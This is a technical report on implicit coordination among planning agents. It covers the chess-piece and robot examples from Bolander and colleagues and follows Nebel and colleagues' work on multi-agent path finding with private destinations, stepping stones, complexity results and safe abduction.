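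Altruism doesn't prevent this. In his 2015 slides, Bolander describes an *altruistic* agent as one that picks the policy needing the fewest actions from others in the worst case. The household robot that tries to spare the man effort is an example. An altruistic Lisa wants Ralph to do nothing, so she moves left every time, as a naively eager Lisa does.

### How likely is an endless run?

The theorem shows only that *some* runs by naively eager agents are infinite. The paper gives no probabilities, but one natural way to add them is to follow Bolander's slides, where each action is "randomly chosen among the agents who wish to act". The following calculation is original to this report.

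Suppose a fair coin decides who moves. Let E3 be the average number of moves still needed from cell 3, and E2 the average from cell 2. By symmetry, the average from cell 4 is also E2. From cell 3, one move takes the piece to cell 2 or cell 4. From cell 2, one move either finishes the task or takes the piece back to cell 3, with equal probability. This gives two equations:

- E3 = 1 + E2
- E2 = 1 + ½ × E3

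Substituting the second into the first gives E3 = 2 + ½ × E3, so E3 = 4. The pair needs four moves on average, but two would be enough if they agreed on a direction.

Every two moves halve the chance that the agents have not finished, so after 20 moves it is 1 in 1,024. No rule excludes an endless run, but its probability is zero. The disagreement delays the agents, and the delay grows on longer boards. If the piece starts d cells from each end, they take d² moves on average. With ten cells on each side, that is 100 moves instead of the 10 they would need if they agreed on an end.

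The result depends on each coin toss being independent of the last. The coin doesn't have to be fair, and a biased one ends the game sooner. If Lisa and Ralph are equally fast machines that always respond to each other's moves, they will alternate, and the piece will never get beyond the cells next to the middle. Bolander and colleagues make no assumption about who moves when, so their guarantees have to hold for this pair too.

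### Choosing the shortest plan first

The obvious remedy is for agents to consider only the shortest plans and, among those, to prefer their own actions. This works on the five-cell board. From cell 3, both ends are two moves away, so Lisa plans to move the piece left and Ralph plans to move it right. If Lisa moves first, the piece lands on cell 2, one move from the left end and three from the right, so Ralph now also plans for it to go left and waits while Lisa finishes.

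When the agents know different things, it is less clear which plan is shortest. The cost of a policy is the largest number of actions it might take. In a variant of the example, the piece is again on cell 3, but Lisa thinks it may be on cell 3 or cell 4, and Ralph thinks it may be on cell 2 or cell 3. For Lisa, going right takes at most two moves, while going left might take three. For Ralph it is the reverse. If each minimises cost based on what they know, Lisa waits for Ralph to go right and Ralph waits for Lisa to go left, so they deadlock even though neither is lazy.

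Bolander and colleagues solve this by measuring each step from the position of the agent who has to take it. They call the result *perspective-sensitive cost*. It is 0 in a state where the policy gives nobody an action. In any other state s,

cost(s) = 1 + the largest cost(s′),

where s′ ranges over every state that could result from an action the policy assigns in s, as the owner of that action sees it. In the earlier notation, these are the designated outcomes of s^owner(a) ⊗ a for each assigned action a. An agent that is unsure which state it is in takes the largest cost among the states it considers possible.

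The policy of going left has a cost of 3. Lisa has to make the first move, and she thinks the piece may be on cell 4. From there, it takes one move to reach cell 3 and two more after that. Ralph knows the piece isn't on cell 4, but he gets the same cost because he has to count Lisa's moves from her point of view. Going right also has a cost of 3, because Ralph has to make those moves and he thinks the piece may be on cell 2.

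| How the cost is measured | Going left | Going right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain cost as Lisa sees it | 3 | 2 |
| Plain cost as Ralph sees it | 2 | 3 |
| Perspective-sensitive cost, for both | 3 | 3 |

The two policies now have the same cost. An *optimally eager* agent chooses a policy with the lowest perspective-sensitive cost and breaks ties in favor of its own actions. More precisely, whenever the policy assigns an action to an agent, no other policy that this agent could know to work may have a lower cost from its perspective. Lisa and Ralph therefore both plan to move, and one of them goes first.

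If it is Lisa, the piece lands on cell 2. According to Bolander and colleagues, Ralph then assigns a cost of 3 to going right and 2 to going left, so he lets her continue. They don't specify what a move reveals, but their figures fit if both agents notice when the piece reaches an end and otherwise learn nothing about its position. In that case, Ralph can work out that the piece is on cell 2, because otherwise it would have reached an end. Lisa still thinks it may be on cell 3, two moves from the left end, so the cost of going left is 2.

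### Why someone always acts

Bolander and colleagues also prove that optimally eager agents with maximal policies never deadlock. The earlier proof doesn't apply here because an optimally eager agent may decline to act if acting would make the plan longer, so they instead look at which agents are waiting for which others.

Suppose Lisa is waiting for Ralph. Ralph could adopt Lisa's policy at the same cost, so if he waits for a third agent instead, his policy must cost no more than hers. The cost therefore never rises along a chain of waiting agents. If the chain led back to Lisa, all the costs in it would have to be equal. Somebody in the chain would then have a policy in which Lisa acts, at the same cost as the one in which she waits, and an optimally eager Lisa would have chosen that policy. So no agent can appear twice, and since there are finitely many agents, the chain ends with someone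 who acts.

The paper only sketches this proof, and one step looks incomplete. The claim that Ralph could take over Lisa's policy "at the same cost" depends on a lemma that the paper states for all policies but does not prove. The lemma says that in any unfinished state, at least one agent with an action to perform sees the same cost as in the actual state. The author's check showed that this is not true of all policies.

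The two ladders provide a counterexample to the lemma. Suppose Anne can fetch her ladder in one action, Bob needs six for his, and once Bob has started, the policy leaves him to finish. In the world where only Anne has a ladder, only she acts, and the cost is 1. But Anne can't rule out that Bob has a ladder too, and in that world he might start first, so from her view the cost is 6. The proof of the theorem needs the lemma only for optimal policies, and this policy isn't optimal for Anne, who could fetch her ladder without involving Bob. The example therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but Bolander and colleagues don't show that the lemma holds for optimal policies.

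### When everyone sees the same things

The strongest positive result concerns tasks with *uniform observability*, in which all the agents start with the same links between worlds and learn the same things from every action. They don't have to know everything. Two people searching a dark house together meet the condition if each sees whatever the other sees.

In such a task, shifting from one agent's perspective to another's changes nothing, so the agents agree on the cost of every policy. Let c be the least cost from the current state. Whoever acts follows a policy of cost c, so after the action the least remaining cost is at most c − 1, whatever the outcome. The others calculate the same remaining cost. They may have had a different route in mind, as Ralph did when he planned to go right, but from the new state they too look for a policy that costs at most c − 1. The remaining cost falls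 by at least 1 with every action and can't go below zero, so the run ends after at most c actions.

A run can end short of the goal only in a deadlock or a dead end. Optimally eager agents don't deadlock, and maximal policies exclude dead ends, so every run succeeds. This holds for any order of moves, including the strict alternation in which the naively eager pair kept acting forever without reaching the goal.

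The agents can have different policies as long as they agree on how much work is left, because this lets each one recognise a partner's move as progress.

### When each agent knows a different target

This agreement can fail when agents know different things. In the final version of the chess example, both ends are targets and both agents can see where the piece is. But each agent knows of only one target, the left end for Lisa and the right end for Ralph, and is unsure whether the other end is also a target.

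There are three possible worlds: only the left end is a target, both ends are, or only the right end is. In the actual world, both ends are targets. Lisa can't tell this world from the first, and Ralph can't tell it from the third. If Lisa relied on Ralph to move the piece right, it might end up on a cell that isn't a target, so every policy she can know to work has her move left. For the same reason, every policy Ralph can know to work has him move right. The piece can again go back and forth between cells 3 and 2 forever.

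Changing the type of agent doesn't help. A lazy Lisa would also move left, because she can avoid acting only if some policy she can know to work lets her. Eagerness, laziness and cost only affect which policy an agent chooses, and here each agent has only one move to choose from. Bolander and colleagues use this to show that for every group of two or more agents of any type, there is a solvable task with unequal knowledge in which at least one of the group's runs fails.

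The theorem rules out a type of agent that succeeds in all solvable tasks. It doesn't imply that agents with different knowledge usually fail, or that a given task will defeat every group. As Nebel and Mattmüller note, it applies only to policies that are independent of history. It doesn't cover agents that draw conclusions from each other's past moves, or that pass around a token giving its holder the right to act.

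### The goal formula and the piece that won't stay put

There is a mistake in the example as Bolander and colleagues print it. Their goal formula is

(t1 → at1) ∧ (t5 → at5),

which means that if cell 1 is a target then the piece is on cell 1, and if cell 5 is a target then the piece is on cell 5. In the actual world both are targets, so the piece would have to be in two places at once. The task would be unsolvable, and a theorem about solvable tasks can't rest on it. The same formula appears in the 2016 workshop version by Bolander and colleagues.

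The surrounding text makes it clear that reaching *either* target is supposed to be enough. Engesser and colleagues write the goal that way in their later version with a lever. For the chess piece, it becomes

(t1 ∧ at1) ∨ (t5 ∧ at5).

With this formula, moving left works in both worlds that Lisa considers possible, and moving right works in both of Ralph's. The task is therefore solvable and serves as an example for the theorem.

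The coin worked when both agents knew the targets, but by the author's calculation it can't work here. Suppose Ralph wins enough tosses to move the piece to cell 5. Ralph then knows the goal is true, but Lisa doesn't. For all she knows, only the left end is a target and the piece is as far from it as it can be. Her maximal policy has to cover that possibility by having her move left. She can't tell that state from the actual one, so by uniformity she must move left in both, which takes the piece off the target. Ralph likewise moves the piece off the left end if Lisa gets it there.

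The probability of finishing is 0 here, whereas it was 1 when both agents knew the targets. The piece still takes four moves on average to first reach a target. In the long run, it is on a target after a quarter of the moves, but each time the agent who doesn't recognise that target moves it away. The example is therefore worse than the back-and-forth run in the paper suggests, because every run is infinite, whoever moves first and however the coin falls.

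This conclusion depends on what counts as success. The four-move average would still hold if an outside observer stopped the agents as soon as the goal was true. But the formal definition requires the run to end by itself, and nothing in this task tells both agents to stop. To address this problem, Engesser and colleagues call a policy *stable* if, whenever it leaves nobody with an action to perform, every agent who could still act knows that the goal is true. Lisa's policy of moving left is not stable, because when the piece reaches cell 1, Ralph could still act and doesn't know that cell 1 is a target.

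Bolander's slides note that every run succeeds if each agent plans to announce its target before moving. Once both have announced their targets, they know the same things and the positive theorem applies. But an agent that minimises cost has no reason to make the announcement. For Lisa, moving left twice has a cost of 2, and announcing her target first would raise it to 3, so the designer of the task has to give her a reason to announce it.

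### Two robots on four cells

Bolander and colleagues end with a task in which unequal knowledge does no lasting harm. Cells 1, 2 and 3 form a row, and cell 4 is below cell 2, so every route between two outer cells goes through cell 2. A square robot must get from cell 1 to cell 3, and a round robot must get from cell 3 to cell 2. Only one robot fits on a cell.

If both robots know both targets, they need five moves. The round robot steps aside into cell 4, the square robot crosses to cell 3, and the round robot moves up to cell 2.

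In the harder version, each robot knows its own target but not the other's. The round robot knows only that the square one is going to cell 3 or cell 4, and the square robot knows only that the round one is going to cell 1 or cell 2. Each still wants both robots to arrive. Bolander and colleagues add one action that lets a robot on its target announce that it has arrived, for instance by visibly powering down. Under Nebel and colleagues' rules, a robot can't move again after announcing.

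The announcement is necessary to show whether a robot standing on a possible target has finished or is only passing through. Suppose the round robot is on cell 1 and the square robot has just reached cell 3. If the square robot has finished, the round robot can safely move to cell 2 and stay there. But if the square robot is still on its way to cell 4, the round robot would block it by staying on cell 2.

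| Stage | Both robots know both targets | Each robot knows only its own target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Round robot: 3 → 2 → 4 | Square robot: 1 → 2 → 4 |
| 2 | Square robot: 1 → 2 → 3 | Round robot: 3 → 2 → 1 |
| 3 | Round robot: 4 → 2 | Square robot: 4 → 2 → 3, then announces |
| 4 | | Round robot: 1 → 2, then announces |
| Moves, without announcements | 5 | 7 |

With private targets, the *square* robot has to step aside first so that the round robot can reach cell 1. Only there can the round robot be sure it won't block the square robot, whether that robot is going to cell 3 or cell 4. Once the square robot has announced its arrival, the round robot can go to its own target. According to Bolander and colleagues, this plan succeeds whichever policy the round robot chooses, as long as the policy is subjectively optimal, meaning that at each step, the robot taking it sees no more efficient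 policy.

The round robot waits instead of stepping aside as before because waiting takes fewer actions in the longest case, again by the author's own count. If the square robot goes first, the longest case takes nine actions, including announcements. If the round robot starts by moving to cell 4, it may be where the square robot needs to go. The square robot would then have to move to cell 3 to let the round robot out, wait for it to get to cell 1, and come back, for a total of eleven actions. An optimally eager round robot therefore prefers the plan in which the square robot starts. The square robot is eager too, so it starts.

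The square robot's target is cell 3, so the round robot could have gone first and finished in five moves. But the round robot cannot know this, so it follows a plan that takes two more moves and works for both of the square robot's possible targets.

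## Finding paths when destinations are private

The theorem by Bolander and colleagues rules out a type of agent that succeeds in every solvable task, but stronger guarantees may hold for narrower families of tasks. Nebel and colleagues study one such family, which developed from the example of two robots on four cells. In these tasks, several agents have to reach their destinations without colliding, and each knows only its own destination.

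The map is a graph, a set of nodes with edges between some of them. Each node has room for one agent. The agents move one at a time, along an edge to an empty node, and everyone sees every move. Every agent wants all the agents to reach their destinations. Nebel and colleagues mention warehouse robots, aircraft taxiing at an airport, and robots that work among people or have no common channel for messages.

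### When everyone knows the destinations

If a central planner knows all the destinations, the task is ordinary *multi-agent path finding*. Kornhauser, Miller and Spirakis showed in 1984 that a program can find a plan in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the task's size. On a graph with |V| nodes, the plan needs O(|V|³) moves, which is at most a constant multiple of |V|³.

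Finding the *shortest* plan is much harder. Ratner and Warmuth proved in 1986 that it is NP-hard even for larger versions of the sliding-tile 15-puzzle. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. These results also assume that agents can go back the way they came. Lev Lehman, Stern and Shani (2026) note in *Privacy Preserving Multi Agent Path Finding* that finding any plan is NP-hard on graphs with one-way edges.

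Nebel and colleagues first remove only the central planner. Each agent plans for everybody, carries out its own moves, and replans when another agent makes a move it didn't expect. The agents all have the same information, so the positive theorem for uniform observability applies, and optimally eager agents always succeed.

The restriction to short plans matters here too. In one example, two robots stand on opposite sides of a ring of eight nodes and want to swap places. They can't pass each other, so they have to go round in the same direction. If they are naively eager, they may set off in opposite directions, undo their own steps and repeat this forever, much as Lisa and Ralph did with the chess piece. If they consider only shortest plans, the second robot follows the first. Once the first robot has stepped clockwise, the swap takes seven more moves clockwise or nine counterclockwise,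 so the second robot goes clockwise too.

However, optimally eager agents have to solve an NP-hard problem at the start and possibly again after every move. A central planner can avoid this because any plan works if all the agents follow it.

### Remembering the moves already made

Agents can also avoid endless runs without looking for shortest plans. Conservative agents replan from the original starting position and begin every new plan with the moves already made. No plan may visit the same position twice, so the agents as a group never return to an earlier position. The number of positions is finite, so the run must end. If the agents are also eager, it can't end early, because one of them always has a move to make. Conservative eager agents therefore always succeed when the destinations are known.

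They may take a very long time, though. Suppose each of n agents has two nodes to itself, a starting node and a destination. They could finish in n moves, but an eager agent acts whenever some successful plan allows it to, even if that means stepping back off its destination.

With three agents, write 0 for an agent on its starting node and 1 for an agent on its destination. The agents could go through these positions:

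000, 100, 110, 010, 011, 001, 101, 111

Each move changes one digit, no position occurs twice, and the agents visit all eight positions before they stop. This takes seven moves instead of three. Such a sequence is called a Gray code, and for n agents there are 2^n positions to go through. With 21 agents, the longest run has 2,097,151 moves. (If n is even, the agents have to leave out at least one position, because every move changes one digit and only an even number of moves can change all of them. The growth is still exponential.)

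This is the worst case, and it requires an unlucky choice of who moves at almost every step. The agents also have to remember all the moves they have made. Nebel and colleagues present conservative agents as a way to avoid NP-hard planning. However, the lecture slides *Multi-Agent Pathfinding with Destination Uncertainty* (Nebel and Mattmüller, 2019) add that the fast polynomial methods may not produce a plan that begins with the required moves unless all the agents use the same algorithm. A conservative agent therefore can't just run a standard path-finding program from the current position.

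### Keeping destinations private

In the harder version, each agent knows its own destination, and everybody knows a set of possible destinations for each agent. The sets don't overlap, so no node can be the destination of two agents. As before, an agent that announces its arrival can't move again. The task is complete when every agent has announced its arrival.

An agent may pass over its destination without announcing anything. If it had to stop the first time it got there, many tasks would become unsolvable, including the one with two robots on four cells. Nebel and colleagues justify the rule against moving again with cases where arrival is visible and final, such as an aircraft at its gate. Other applications don't need this rule. Gabay, Morag and colleagues (2026), in *The Reachability Objective in Multi-Agent Path Finding*, let agents leave after visiting their targets, as a delivery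 robot would. Their planner plans for all agents centrally, and in some crowded environments it can handle 1,000 more agents than planners that require every agent to end up on its target.

In terms of dynamic epistemic logic, each combination of possible destinations is a world, and two worlds are linked for an agent if that agent has the same destination in both. Moves are public and announcements only remove possibilities, so no action adds a world. The agents' common knowledge therefore consists only of where everybody is and which destinations are still possible for each agent. This makes the problem much simpler than epistemic planning in general, which is undecidable.

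To plan a step for its partner, a robot has to shift to the partner's perspective. It must consider all the partner's possible destinations and ignore what it knows about its own destination, because the partner doesn't have that information.

### A branching plan on four nodes

Nebel and colleagues work through an example with four nodes in a ring, numbered 1 to 4 clockwise. The square robot is on node 1 and the round robot on node 2.

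| Robot | Start | Actual destination | Other possible destination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Round | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The square robot can make this plan:

1. The square robot moves to node 4.
2. The round robot moves to node 1. If that is its destination, it announces its arrival, and the square robot then goes to node 2 or 3 and does the same.
3. If the round robot's destination is node 4, it says nothing. The square robot again goes to node 2 or 3 and announces its arrival.
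4. The round robot moves to node 4 and announces its arrival there, or announces it on node 1.

The square robot knows it is going to node 3, but its plan includes a branch for node 2 because the round robot has to be sure the plan works in both cases.

In the second option in step 4, the round robot announces its arrival on node 1, even though the plan reaches this step only if the robot's destination is node 4. The plan needs this option because the square robot acts before step 4 and can't tell why the round robot is still silent. The square robot has to know that the plan works whichever destination the round robot has. No actual run takes this branch, but the planner still has to check it and include it in the plan's cost.

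This plan takes up to 7 actions, including announcements. Nebel and Mattmüller describe another plan, in which the square robot goes straight to node 3 and waits there, announcing nothing. The round robot can then reach either of its possible destinations, after which the square robot stays or moves to node 2. The second plan also takes up to 7 actions.

But the square robot can use a shorter plan because it knows that its destination is node 3. It can go there and announce its arrival at once, which takes three actions. The round robot then needs at most three more, for a total of at most six. This plan is possible only if the square robot finishes before its partner acts. Once its plan includes a step for the partner, the square robot has to treat its own destination as unknown.

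### Stepping stones

A plan for many agents could branch every time the acting agent changes, and the number of branches would grow quickly. Nebel and colleagues show that most of this branching is unnecessary.

A position is a *stepping stone* for an agent if the agent can reach each of its possible destinations from there without anyone else moving, and if, whichever destination it goes to, a working plan for the remaining agents exists after it announces its arrival.

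In the first plan for the four-node ring, there is no stepping stone after the square robot's opening move. The square robot is on node 4, which may be the round robot's destination, and the round robot is on node 2, which may be the square robot's. When the round robot moves to node 1, it creates a stepping stone for the square robot, which can now reach both node 2 and node 3. In Nebel and Mattmüller's plan, the square robot creates a stepping stone for the round robot by moving to node 3.

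The stepping-stone theorem says that if there is an i-strong plan of cost k, there is also one of cost k or less that branches only at stepping stones. The proof looks at any point where a plan branches on an agent's destination:

1. If the agent announces its arrival in every branch before anyone else acts, it can reach all its possible destinations without help, and the rest of the plan works in each case. The position is therefore a stepping stone.
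2. Otherwise, there is a branch in which the agent hands over without an announcement. The others still don't know its destination, so the rest of that branch has to work for all of them.
3. The agent can therefore follow this branch whatever its destination is, and the planner can delete the others. Deleting branches never makes the longest run longer.

In the four-node example, this removes the branching in step 2. The round robot moves to node 1 and says nothing, even if node 1 is its destination. It can announce its arrival after the square robot has finished.

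The theorem also implies that if a task has an i-strong plan, it has one whose runs take O(|V|⁴) moves. Each run of this plan goes from one stepping stone to the next, and at each one an agent finishes for good. There are fewer agents than nodes, so a run uses fewer than |V| stepping stones. Kornhauser and colleagues showed that getting from one position to another takes O(|V|³) moves, so the whole run takes O(|V|⁴).

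### When only some agents can find a plan

When destinations are private, agents can disagree about whether a task is solvable. Nebel and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five nodes, v1 to v5, and a sixth node attached to the middle one. A square robot is going to v1, but the other robots think it might be going to v4. A round robot is going to v5, but the others think it might be going to v2. A triangular robot can finish only after the other two.

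The triangular robot can't find a plan, because neither of the other two robots can ever have a stepping stone. If the square robot finishes before the round one, it may, for all the triangular robot knows, stop for good on v4, which cuts v5 off from the rest of the map. The round robot may need v5 or v2, and these are now on opposite sides of the square robot. If the round robot finishes first, it may stop on v2 and cause the same problem for the square robot.

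The square robot does have a plan, because it knows that its destination is v1. It can go there and announce its arrival, leaving the way clear for the round robot to reach either v2 or v5. The round robot has a similar plan that starts with going to v5.

A task is *subjectively solvable* if at least one agent has a strong plan for it. It is *objectively solvable* if a single plan is strong for every agent, so it works even without knowledge of the first agent's destination. The example is subjectively but not objectively solvable. If the triangular robot is removed, each remaining robot has a plan it knows will work, but the task is still not objectively solvable because no single plan is strong for both.

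If only one agent can know that a plan works, the plan begins with that agent going to its own destination and announcing its arrival before anyone else acts. If another agent acted earlier, the rest of the plan would have to work for every destination the first agent might have, and the plan would then be strong for everyone.

In some tasks, no agent has a strong plan, but the agents could still solve them by drawing conclusions from each other's detours. Nebel explores this possibility in *Some Thoughts on Forward Induction in Multi-Agent-Path Finding Under Destination Uncertainty*.

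### Conservative agents still succeed

Conservative eager agents keep their guarantee when destinations are private if they follow one extra rule. When an agent announces its arrival, the others revise the *starting* position from which they replan, as if they had known that agent's destination from the beginning. Without this rule, the triangular robot would never find a plan, because each new plan would have to start with the square robot's move to v1, and no such plan is strong for everyone from the original starting position.

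Suppose the square robot moves to v1 but hasn't yet announced its arrival. The round robot had a working plan until then, but under the rule it now needs one that begins with the square robot's move and works for both of that robot's possible destinations. No such plan exists, so the round robot waits. Only the square robot can continue. Once it announces its arrival, the other two can both find plans.

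Success is therefore certain if at least one agent has a strong plan at the start. But runs can still be exponentially long. Known destinations are a special case of private ones, so the Gray-code example applies here too.

### Optimally eager agents can go round in circles

The guarantee for optimally eager agents doesn't hold when destinations are private. Bolander and colleagues had already shown that such agents can fail when they know different things, but their example, the chess piece with two possible targets, wasn't a path-finding task. Nebel and colleagues therefore constructed a map on which two robots repeat the same four moves forever, even though the task is objectively solvable.

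Robot 1 starts on node v1 and is going to v3, but for all Robot 2 knows it may be going to v9, which is far away. Robot 2 starts on v6 and is going to v4, but for all Robot 1 knows it may be going to v2. Whichever robot is planning can choose between two kinds of plan:

- **Finishing first:** the robot goes straight to its destination and announces its arrival, and then its partner does the same. The cost is the robot's actual distance, plus the greatest distance its partner may have to go, plus 2 for the announcements.
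- **Involving the partner earlier:** the robot waits, or moves somewhere temporarily, and its partner acts before it has finished. The plan now has to allow for all the robot's possible destinations, so the cost is at least the greatest distance that *each* robot may have to go, plus 2.

At the start, Robot 2 is three moves from v4, and Robot 1 may have to travel nine moves to v9. Finishing first therefore gives a total of 3 + 9 + 2 = 14. Involving Robot 1 earlier gives a total at least as high, because v4 is also the farthest that Robot 2 may have to go. Robot 2 sets off for v4. The table shows how the run continues if the robots take turns.

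| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot to move | Cost of finishing first | Cost of involving the partner earlier | Move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v1 | v6 | 2 | 14 | at least 14 | v6 → v7 |
| v1 | v7 | 1 | 10 | at least 13 | v1 → v5 |
| v5 | v7 | 2 | impossible | 14 | v7 → v6 |
| v5 | v6 | 1 | 13 | at least 13 | v5 → v1 |

In the second row, Robot 1 sees a short route to v3 and moves to v5, which blocks every route that Robot 2 could take to v4. In the third row, Robot 2's best plans have it either wait or go back to v6. These are equally good, but an eager agent prefers to move, so Robot 2 goes back. There it blocks Robot 1's short route, so in the last row Robot 1 takes a longer one that leads back through v1. Both robots are now on their starting nodes.

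In the proof for uniform observability, the remaining cost falls with every move, but here the chosen plans cost 14, 10, 14, 13 and then 14 again. Nebel and colleagues give two reasons why the cost does not fall steadily. The planning robot knows its own destination, so it counts the cost differently from its partner. Also, when a robot replans from a position its partner has created, the new plan may cost more than the old one.

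As with the chess piece, the endless run depends on the order in which the agents move. If Robot 2 could take its first four actions in a row, it would reach v4 and announce its arrival, and Robot 1 could then finish. The example shows that optimally eager agents are not guaranteed to succeed, but it doesn't show how often they fail.

### Combining memory with short plans

Nebel and colleagues solve this by combining the two types. A *conservative, optimally eager* agent applies the optimally eager rule only to plans that begin with the moves already made. Such agents always succeed if some agent has a strong plan at the start, and they take a polynomial number of actions.

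The proof relies on each agent having to ignore its own destination when it plans from its partner's perspective. Suppose Robot 2 moves first. Robot 1 must now plan from the beginning, with a first step by Robot 2, so it takes Robot 2's perspective, in which Robot 1's destination is unknown. Once Robot 1 has also moved, Robot 2 must likewise ignore its own destination. From then on, both robots plan using only common knowledge, so they agree on the cost of every plan, and the remaining cost can't rise.

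The first agent can make at most |V| − 1 moves in a row before it announces its arrival or another agent acts, because a longer run would visit a node twice. The rest of the execution takes O(|V|⁴) steps by the stepping-stone theorem. The theorem of Bolander and colleagues doesn't rule out this result, because it applies only to policies that don't depend on history.

In the example, Robot 2 again starts by moving to v7. Robot 1 can no longer use its plan of cost 10, which relied on its private knowledge that it is going to v3. Its best plans now cost 16, whether it waits or moves to v5. Because it is eager, it moves to v5, and Robot 2 goes back to v6 as before. But now Robot 1 can't return to v1, because that would recreate the starting position. It waits while Robot 2 steps off the main route, which creates a stepping stone for Robot 1 and resolves the conflict.

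The guarantee requires Robot 1 to give up a plan that it knows would take at most 10 more actions if Robot 2 cooperated, and to adopt one that may take 16. The benefit is that both robots now measure progress in the same way.

### How hard it is to find a plan

Although the plans are fairly short, finding them is hard. Nebel and colleagues prove that deciding whether there is a strong plan with a cost of at most k is *PSPACE-complete*. This means that it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The class of all such problems, PSPACE, contains all of NP, the problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that it also contains harder problems.

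The problem is in PSPACE because of the stepping-stone theorem. A plan may have exponentially many runs, but each run is short, so a program can examine them one at a time and reuse the same memory.

To prove that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE, Nebel and colleagues translate logical formulas into maps. An example is the formula "for every value of x1 there is a value of x2 such that, for every value of x3, (x1 or x2 or not x3) and (not x1 or x2 or x3) are both true." Each variable becomes an agent that has to go to either a "true" node or a "false" node.

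- An agent for a "for every" variable has both nodes as possible destinations, so the plan has to work for both.
- An agent for a "there is" variable has a destination further on, which another agent occupies at first. It has to wait on one of the two nodes, and the planner chooses which.
- Each of the two statements also becomes an agent. It can get through the map by the shortest route only if the choices of the variable agents make its statement true.

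The map has a plan within the action limit exactly when the formula is true. The limit in the paper is slightly too low because it leaves out the last move of each "there is" agent, from its waiting node to its destination. For the formula above, the paper's expression gives 52 actions, but the plan needs 53. Adding the missing moves corrects the limit, and the theorem still holds.

The difficulty comes from the number of agents. Even this small formula needs 12 agents, most of them packed into a single row, and Nebel and colleagues doubt that anything similar occurs in practice. If the number of agents is fixed at c, a program can find the lowest cost in polynomial time, O(|V|^(c² + c)). The program goes through all possible positions, picks out the stepping stones, computes the shortest way to each, and solves the smaller task that remains after one agent has finished.

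For two agents the bound is |V|⁶, though Nebel and Mattmüller outline a method that needs only |V|⁵. The bound rises to |V|¹² for three agents and |V|³⁰ for five. Planners can also translate the problem into nondeterministic planning, where actions may have several outcomes.

In *A Heuristic Agent in Multi Agent Path Finding Under Destination Uncertainty*, Berger, Ragni and Nebel compared the implicitly coordinated planner with a simple heuristic agent, which guesses where its partners are going and steps aside if their paths may conflict with its own. They generated 35,228 tasks on grids of 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 nodes, with two or three agents and two or three possible destinations each. The heuristic agent was faster on some tasks but failed on others. It also solved tasks from a further set of 16,000 with four or five agents, which they didn't give to the planner because the planner took too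 long.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Berger and colleagues had the agents act in rounds, which the planner was not designed for, and only the heuristic could use past observations. Still, the planner's difficulty with four agents on a small grid suggests that being polynomial for a fixed number of agents helps in practice mainly with two or three.

### What communication saves

Nebel and colleagues conclude that their results demonstrate "the value of communicating about plans before execution starts". Communication can help by letting the agents share their destinations, a plan, or both.

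| What the agents share | What they have to find | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destinations and a plan | Any plan | Polynomial |
| Destinations only | A shortest plan | NP-hard |
| Neither | A branching plan of least cost | PSPACE-hard |

The second row assumes optimally eager agents. Conservative eager agents don't need shortest plans, but they may need exponentially many moves. The figures also describe the worst case as the number of agents grows, so they don't imply that two robots in a corridor should always stop to communicate. But sending a message can take very little effort by comparison. If each agent announced its destination at the start, one message per agent would turn the hardest problem in the table into the one in the row above.

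Agents may not want to send that message, even if they can. Lev Lehman and colleagues consider police, fire and private security vehicles that must avoid each other without revealing their routes. Each real agent invents several mock agents with false starting points and destinations, and submits these along with its real ones. One agent then computes a plan for all the real and mock agents, and each real agent follows only its own path. If every agent submits k pairs of starting points and destinations, the others can't narrow its planned location at any time to fewer than k nodes.

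This is explicit coordination, because everyone follows a plan that one agent computed. The agents don't have to reason about what their partners know, since a standard path-finding program can do the planning. But that program has to find routes for k times as many agents, and the mock agents take up space on the map that the real ones could have used.

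## Learning from a partner's moves and controlling turns

An agent's moves can reveal its destination even when it keeps that destination private. In the theory so far, its partners ignore this evidence. Even conservative agents, who remember every past move, use their memory only to avoid repeating positions. They don't use what game theorists call *forward induction*, which is inferring a partner's aim or knowledge from its past moves on the assumption that those moves were rational.

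### What a detour reveals

Nebel uses a six-node map to show what this inference can add. Nodes v1 to v5 form a row, and v6 branches off the middle node, v3. Each robot knows its own destination and its partner's two possible destinations.

| Robot | Start | Actual destination | Other possible destination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square | v2 | v4 | v1 |
| Round | v4 | v2 | v5 |

The robots have to swap places, and v6 is the obvious place to step aside. If the square robot goes there, the round robot can reach both v2 and v5, but stopping on v2 would cut v1 off from the rest of the map. Only the square robot knows that it doesn't need v1, so the round robot can't be sure that finishing on v2 is safe. The move to v6 therefore doesn't create a stepping stone, and no other move by the square robot does either. The same problem arises with the roles reversed, so neither robot has a strong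 plan.

The round robot has just seen the square robot move away from v1. If v1 had been the square robot's destination, that robot could have moved there in one step and announced its arrival, and the round robot could then have reached either of its own destinations. The detour only makes sense if the square robot is going to v4, so the round robot can go to v2 and announce its arrival. The square robot then goes to v4.

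### When an inference is safe

Abduction means inferring the best explanation of an observation, and that explanation can be wrong. For example, a mechanic may assume that a broken machine has one fault when it has two. On the six-node map, such a mistake could be permanent. If the square robot really was going to v1 and took a pointless detour, the round robot would trap it by stopping on v2.

Nebel's rule of *safe abduction* therefore eliminates a destination only if the observed moves would have been irrational for an agent going there. The observation is an uninterrupted series of moves by one agent. For each destination that the agent might have, its partners compare two costs:

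- the cost of the shortest plan that starts with the observed moves
- the cost of the shortest plan in which the same agent starts differently

If the second cost is lower, they drop the destination. If the costs are equal, they keep it, and if no plan exists, the cost is infinite. In the example, the comparison looks like this, counting announcements as actions:

| Square robot's destination | Shortest plan without the detour | Shortest plan with the detour | Conclusion |
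| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v1 | 5 actions | at least 9 actions | drop |
| v4 | no plan | 8 actions | keep |

The eight-action plan works only because the round robot will draw the right conclusion, and Nebel allows plans to rely on such inferences. The first row is enough to eliminate v1, so the reasoning isn't circular and the round robot doesn't have to assume that its partner was trying to send a signal.

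All the agents see the moves and can make the same comparison, so it becomes common knowledge that v1 is no longer possible. They can then use the shorter list of destinations for the rest of the plan and base later inferences on it. In a larger example with three robots on ten nodes, a triangular robot eliminates two of its three possible destinations by passing up one and then the other. Its partners then know where it is going and can clear the way.

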